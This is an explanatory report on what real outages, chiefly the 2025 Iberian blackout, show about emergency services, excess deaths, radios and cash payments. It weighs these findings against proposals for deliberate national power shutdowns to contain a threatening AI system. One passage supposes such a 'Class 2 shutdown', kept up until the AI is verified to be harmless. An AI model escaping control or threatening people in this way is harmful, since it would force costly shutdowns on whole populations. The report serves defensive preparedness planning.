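When the power failed in Spain, traffic lights, lifts, petrol pumps and many card terminals stopped at once. Mobile coverage failed later and unevenly, because each mast worked only until its batteries or generator ran out. *Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, 2025) gathered reports from ambulance services across the country and found that none had a plan for a blackout. In some areas people could not get through to the emergency number, 112.

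Some ambulance services still had older VHF radios, which don't need the mobile network, but staff rarely used them and often did not know how. The services stopped non-urgent journeys to save capacity. Ambulances parked at hospitals could charge their equipment from the hospitals' generators, and many hospitals also used generators to keep their scanners and records running.

Landline telephones were less useful than in past blackouts. Copper lines carry power from the exchange, but fibre lines need electricity in the home. As companies replace copper with fibre, they are unintentionally making the telephone less useful as a fallback.

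Battery radios still worked during the 2025 Iberian blackout, and stations with generators could broadcast news to them. This mattered because the authorities sent no mass text alerts. A photograph published with Maturana and Blackburn (2026), in *'Perfect storm of multiple factors' behind 2025 Iberia power blackout, experts say*, shows a man selling battery radios and torches in Barcelona, which suggests that some people had to buy a radio in a hurry. People can learn from a radio when the power should return, but they cannot use it to call an ambulance.

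Patients who depended on electrical equipment at home were in the most danger. Most home oxygen machines have no battery, and portable ones last two to eight hours. Spain took more than ten hours to restore half its power supply, so even the longest-lasting batteries would have run out. Many patients went to hospitals, and at least one person died when a home ventilator stopped.

### How many people died

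Officials confirmed eight deaths, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Four came from dangers such as generator fumes and candle fires. To find less obvious deaths, researchers have compared total deaths with the number expected without a blackout.

| Study | Extra deaths in Spain over three days | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| García-García and colleagues | 147 | 35 fewer to 330 more |
| Konstantinoudis and Riou | 167 | 28 to 300 more |

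The earlier estimate in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) could be due to chance. The data also arrived late because the blackout interrupted death reporting for several days.

Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimated excess deaths using data from 2010 to 2024 and allowed for temperature, public holidays and Covid-19. They found an increase in deaths mainly on the two days after the blackout and among women aged 85 or over, with no clear increase in Portugal. Over the whole week, the estimate for Spain fell to 72 excess deaths, and the true number could easily have been zero. One explanation is that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have.

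The blackout therefore probably killed more people than officials counted, though perhaps not many more. Multiplying the death toll by 30 would not give a sensible estimate for a month without power. The weather was mild, most hospitals had enough generator fuel for one day, and people could eat the food already in their kitchens, but those protections would run out in a longer shutdown.

### How the outages compare with the proposals

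| Outage | Duration | What failed first | What kept working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonga, 2022 | 38 days without the main cable | International calls and internet | Satellite phones, boats and, within a week, limited calls |
| Rogers, Canada, 2022 | About a day for most customers | Phones, internet and debit payments | Other networks, cash and many credit cards |
| Iran, 2019 and 2026 | About a week, then several weeks at a time | Foreign websites and messaging apps | Electricity and many domestic services |
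| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | About 4 to 22 hours | Traffic lights, lifts and card terminals | Radios, cash and hospitals with generators |

None of these outages lasted as long or reached as far as the most severe proposals would require. Iran's shutdowns went on for weeks, but the government left the electricity on and kept a domestic network running. Spain and Portugal lost power for less than a day, and engineers began restoring it immediately. In a Class 2 shutdown, officials would have to keep the power off until they had verified that the AI system was no longer a threat, and nobody knows how long that would take. All of these countries could still receive some form of outside help, which might be unavailable if other governments had shut down too.

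A deliberate shutdown could be less harmful than an unplanned outage in one respect, because officials would choose when it started. With a day's warning, hospitals could fill their fuel tanks, patients could move to places with generators, and officials could start with the areas best able to cope. But the threat may not leave time for a warning, and a warning could set off a rush for food, fuel and cash.

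### Cash when the terminals are dead

Paying in cash requires neither electricity nor a network. *Keep calm and carry cash* (Faella and Zamora-Pérez, 2025), a study for the European Central Bank, examined demand for cash in four crises. In the Iberian blackout, card spending in the affected areas fell by about 41–42%, and estimated total consumption in Spain fell by 34%. These estimates rely on bank data, which omit purchases made with cash people already had, so total consumption probably fell somewhat less than estimated.

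Cash machines failed along with the terminals, so people could spend only the cash they were carrying or had at home. In an earlier survey, 39% of people in Spain said they kept some cash at home as a precaution. Once the power returned, withdrawals on the mainland ran about 40% higher than the researchers' model predicted. People seem to have replaced the cash they had spent and taken out extra. Withdrawals also jumped on Spain's islands, which never lost power.

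The other three crises tell less about paying in a shutdown, because the electricity stayed on. They do show how quickly people ask for notes when they are worried:

- In the first 90 days of the Covid-19 pandemic, people and banks took about €19.5 billion more in notes than the researchers would have expected.
- In the month after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, demand rose by 36% in five nearby euro countries, including Finland.
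- During the Greek debt crisis, demand was about €11 billion above normal after six months, and the government limited withdrawals.

A warning of a shutdown would probably produce a similar rush, so households need to hold cash beforehand. Authorities in the Netherlands, Austria and Finland suggest roughly €70 to €100 per person, or enough for about three days. For 50 million people, the total would be €3.5 billion to €5 billion. No single failure could disable cash reserves spread across millions of homes, but poorer families may be unable to set aside several hundred euros.

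After three days, banknotes would collect in shops' tills while households ran out. Normally, shops deposit their takings at a bank and customers withdraw the cash again. During a long shutdown, bank staff would have to handle this by hand and keep written records of withdrawals, or shops would have to let trusted customers buy on credit.

### Keeping cash usable in the Nordic countries

Holding cash is useless if shops no longer take it. In Sweden, the share of people who used cash for their latest purchase in a shop fell from about 40% in 2010 to around 10% a decade later. As cash use falls, shops have less reason to keep tills, and banks close the counters where shops deposit their takings. Fax is similarly losing its value as a fallback in Japan.

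Nordic governments have taken different steps to keep cash usable. Since 2021 Swedish law has required the largest banks to keep cash services available across the country, and a 2024 government inquiry proposed requiring sellers of essentials such as food and medicine to accept cash. Norway strengthened customers' right to pay with cash in shops in October 2024, and Danish shops already had to accept it during most of the day. Finland has explored cash machines that would keep working when digital systems fail.

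Sweden's central bank has also pressed banks and shops to let customers pay for essentials by card when the network is down, with a target date of July 2026. The terminal stores the payment and sends it later, so the shop or bank accepts some risk that the customer's account is empty. Offline payments would have helped Canadian shops during the Rogers failure, since they still had power. In a blackout they would work only until the terminals' batteries ran out, so they can't fully replace cash.

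A shop that is legally required to accept cash might still be unable to run on it. Its till might not open without power, its prices might exist only on a computer, and its staff might never have counted out change. Shops could test this by trading for an hour each year with the terminals and price scanners switched off.
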